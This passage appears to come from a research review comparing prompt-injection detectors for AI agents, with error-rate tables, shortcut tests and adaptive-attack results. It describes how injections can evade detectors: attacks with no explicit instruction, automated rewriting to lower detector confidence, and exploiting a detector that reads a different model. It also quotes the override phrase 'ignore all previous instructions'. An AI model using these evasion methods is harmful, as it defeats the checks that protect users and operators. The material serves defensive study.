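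AlignSentinel uses the target model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens, one from the tool output and one from the user's request, it collects the weights from all layers and heads. The simpler version averages these over all the pairs and gives the result to a classifier. The more accurate version first passes each pair's weights through a small neural network. Jia and colleagues observed that tokens in misaligned texts attend less to the user's request. The method needs the user's request, so it can't screen a document in advance.

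They used GPT-4o to write a benchmark covering eight areas, such as coding, messaging and shopping, with ten agents in each. They trained on eight of the agents in each area and tested on the other two. The table gives error rates for indirect prompt injection, averaged over the eight areas. Aligned instructions and texts without instructions both count as harmless.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
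|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, more accurate version | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa text classifier | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Attention Tracker | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| DataSentinel | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| TaskTracker | 19.9% | 24.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 88.9% |

AlignSentinel's averages are slightly higher in a separate summary in the paper, with 1% of harmless texts flagged and 2% of attacks missed. Attention Tracker monitors a few attention heads for a shift away from the user's request. DataSentinel checks whether a specially trained model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier from Meta that looks for known attack patterns. Jia and colleagues did not test InstructDetector.

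AlignSentinel retrained TaskTracker and DeBERTa on its own examples, with aligned instructions labelled as harmless. DeBERTa then came close to AlignSentinel's performance, although it reads only the tool output, not the user's request. This suggests that the wording alone is usually enough to identify an attack in this benchmark. That is less surprising given that GPT-4o wrote the attacks as malicious instructions, which also makes the benchmark a poor test of sentences that are right for one request and wrong for another. TaskTracker made far more errors even though it had access to the request, so that access is not enough by itself.

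The DeBERTa result is fairly encouraging for InstructDetector. Adding harmless instructions, labelled as such, to its training set might remove many of its false alarms without changing the design. The third class seems to matter less. When Jia and colleagues trained the simpler version of AlignSentinel with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, it flagged about 1% of harmless texts and missed less than 1% of attacks.

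False alarms partly returned on unfamiliar material. On OpenPromptInjection, an older benchmark built from standard language tasks, the simpler version of AlignSentinel flagged 15% of harmless texts and the more accurate version flagged 6%. Both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, InstructDetector's default model.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath studied a similar problem in linear probes on an agent's hidden states. They used six open models in AgentDojo's four simulated applications, and read the hidden state just before the agent acted on a tool output. Standard training for such a probe compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. The probe can then succeed by detecting the position in the conversation or the format of the attack.

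To test this, they took attacks written as a formatted message from the user to the model and changed one thing at a time. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the conversation without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, such as one saying that a planning review has moved to Friday. A third version replaces the injection with a plain instruction to a human reader. A fourth keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting.

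Kale and Vishwanath then trained new probes, adding clean twins and look-alikes to the harmless examples and plain-text attacks to the attack examples. The table shows the median share that each kind of probe flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications appeared in training, though with different tasks.

| Text | Familiar, standard probe | Familiar, new probe | Unfamiliar, standard probe | Unfamiliar, new probe |
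|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new examples removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. The probes flagged far fewer harmless instructions, even though none of the added examples were of that kind. In unfamiliar applications, false alarms also fell, but detection of plain-text attacks dropped from 95% to 58%.

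When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins in unfamiliar applications, the new examples raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

The very high false-alarm rates also depend on the threshold. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 14% of harmless instructions in familiar applications, and the new probe flagged 12%. The new examples still reduced false alarms on look-alikes at that threshold, from 22% to 2%.

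The added examples also helped a much simpler detector. Kale and Vishwanath used them to train a classifier on word counts from the tool output, and it flagged only 11% of harmless instructions in familiar applications. But with the same threshold in unfamiliar applications, it caught only 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 82% for the new probe. Better training examples therefore help even without hidden states, but hidden states seem to help a threshold carry over to unfamiliar applications.

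### Could InstructDetector rely on a shortcut?

A logistic regression that used no hidden states, only seven numbers about the conversation such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the standard test for familiar applications. Against clean twins, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already warned in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that a high score on attacked versus clean inputs is not by itself evidence that a probe detects malicious content. They based this on a study of one agent that reads both text and screenshots.

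InstructDetector processes each document alone, so it can't use position in a conversation as a shortcut. But its attack examples are articles with an instruction inserted, and a classifier could learn to detect the added length or the interruption of the article's subject. Accuracy is much lower with the base version of the detector model, which is evidence against the classifier relying on these cues.

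A version of the clean-twin test would settle this more directly. Researchers could insert an unrelated factual sentence into one copy of an article, where the instruction would go, and a harmless instruction to a human reader into another copy. If InstructDetector flagged the factual sentence, it would be responding to the insertion itself. If it flagged only the harmless instruction, it would be detecting instructions as designed, and the false alarm would come from treating every instruction as an attack.

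### Attacks without an explicit instruction

InstructDetector assumes that every injection contains an instruction, but a text can influence an agent without telling it to do anything. In the medical example, an attacker could replace the instruction to recommend one company's drug with invented trial results that favour the drug. An assistant that trusted the article might give the same advice. This falls outside the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, but it can harm the user just as much.

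Other cases are less clear. A line in a shared to-do list may look like an ordinary note, but it acts as a command once a user asks an agent to work through the list, even though the text has not changed.

WAInjectBench, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, includes attacks without explicit instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that WAInjectBench showed existing detectors perform substantially worse on these attacks and on attacks that don't visibly change a page. That finding is about detectors in general, but InstructDetector has a particular reason to do poorly on attacks without explicit instructions, because every attack in its training set contains one.

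### Does evading the detector weaken the attack?

Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily evade InstructDetector without weakening the attack, because the detector relies on the same change in the model that makes an injection work.

The argument would be strongest if the detector read the target model's internal states while that model processed the user's request and the document together. InstructDetector usually reads a different model and gives it only the document, so an attacker just needs a text that has little effect on that model but a large effect on the target model when combined with the user's request. Even when the text does change the internal states, the classifier could miss the change because it was trained on only 200 texts.

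Some evidence suggests that the signal carries over between models. In the BIPIA tests, InstructDetector stopped nearly all the attacks that would have worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-7B, neither of which was the detector model. But those attacks were fixed in advance, so they show little about an attacker trying to get past the detector.

Gupta and Tembey tested a related prediction, that if detection and success depend on the same change in the model, a detector should find successful attacks at least as easily as failed ones. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and used another language model to judge whether each response had followed the injected instruction. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. They then measured how well several detectors separated each group of attacks, successful and failed, from the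 same 1,000 harmless texts. The table gives the AUROC for three of these detectors.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield, the linear probe most similar to InstructDetector, did worse on the successful attacks with both models, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. On Qwen, its score for them was not far above chance. One possible explanation is that crude attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, are easy both for a probe to detect and for a recent model to refuse. A less obvious attack would then be more likely both to evade the probe and to get the model to comply.

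The comparison did not include InstructDetector, so the result is only limited evidence about it. Gupta and Tembey also adapted PIShield by giving it the user's task and the external content in one prompt, whereas it normally receives the content alone. They replaced some failed attacks with stronger variants that succeeded, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The program that wrote these variants had no access to the detectors' scores, but the successful attacks may still differ from the failed ones in style as well as in effect.

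The pattern also isn't common to all probes on hidden states. The exposure probe, which Dong and colleagues trained to recognise when an agent has just read an injection, separated successful attacks better than ignored ones on both models. Kale and Vishwanath used the same training method for their standard probe. In unfamiliar applications, both that probe and their new one separated successful attacks better than ignored ones on five of the six models, and equally well on the sixth.

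These probes were trained on agent prompts that included the user's task and the conversation. PIShield was trained on separate texts with and without injections, as InstructDetector was, so its results are probably a better guide to how InstructDetector would behave. The training examples may explain why the results differ, but neither study isolates their effect.

Attention Tracker performed best of the detectors on successful attacks. Its score rises when the target model's attention moves away from the user's request just before the model responds. Gupta and Tembey suggest that this score comes closer to measuring the attacker's control over the response than a probe that only detects whether an injection is present. InstructDetector can't measure this shift because its input doesn't include the user's request.

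### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would test the argument directly. Wen and colleagues report no such test in their May 2025 preprint. Their code and the default detector model are public, so an operator can't count on the method staying secret.

The closest supporting evidence comes from AlignSentinel. Jia and colleagues used a program to revise injected instructions, both to make the target model give the attacker's chosen answer and to lower the detector's confidence that the instructions were misaligned. AlignSentinel missed almost none of the attacks before the revisions, but afterwards it missed 5% with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

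The revised attacks were also much weaker. Without any defence, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 20% on Qwen, from 49% to 19% on Mistral and from 41% to 17% on Llama. An attack has to pass the detector before it can succeed, so at most 5% to 8% of the revised attacks could have succeeded with the detector in place. If evasion and success were independent, about 1% would have.

This is the tradeoff that Wen and colleagues predict, but AlignSentinel has advantages that InstructDetector lacks. AlignSentinel reads the target model itself, with the user's request in the prompt, so a text that leaves its measurements unchanged is more likely to leave the target model's behaviour unchanged. The program revised each attack for only 50 rounds, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Kale and Vishwanath note that other research has found that attackers can evade probes on hidden states,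 though they did not test their own probes against such evasion.
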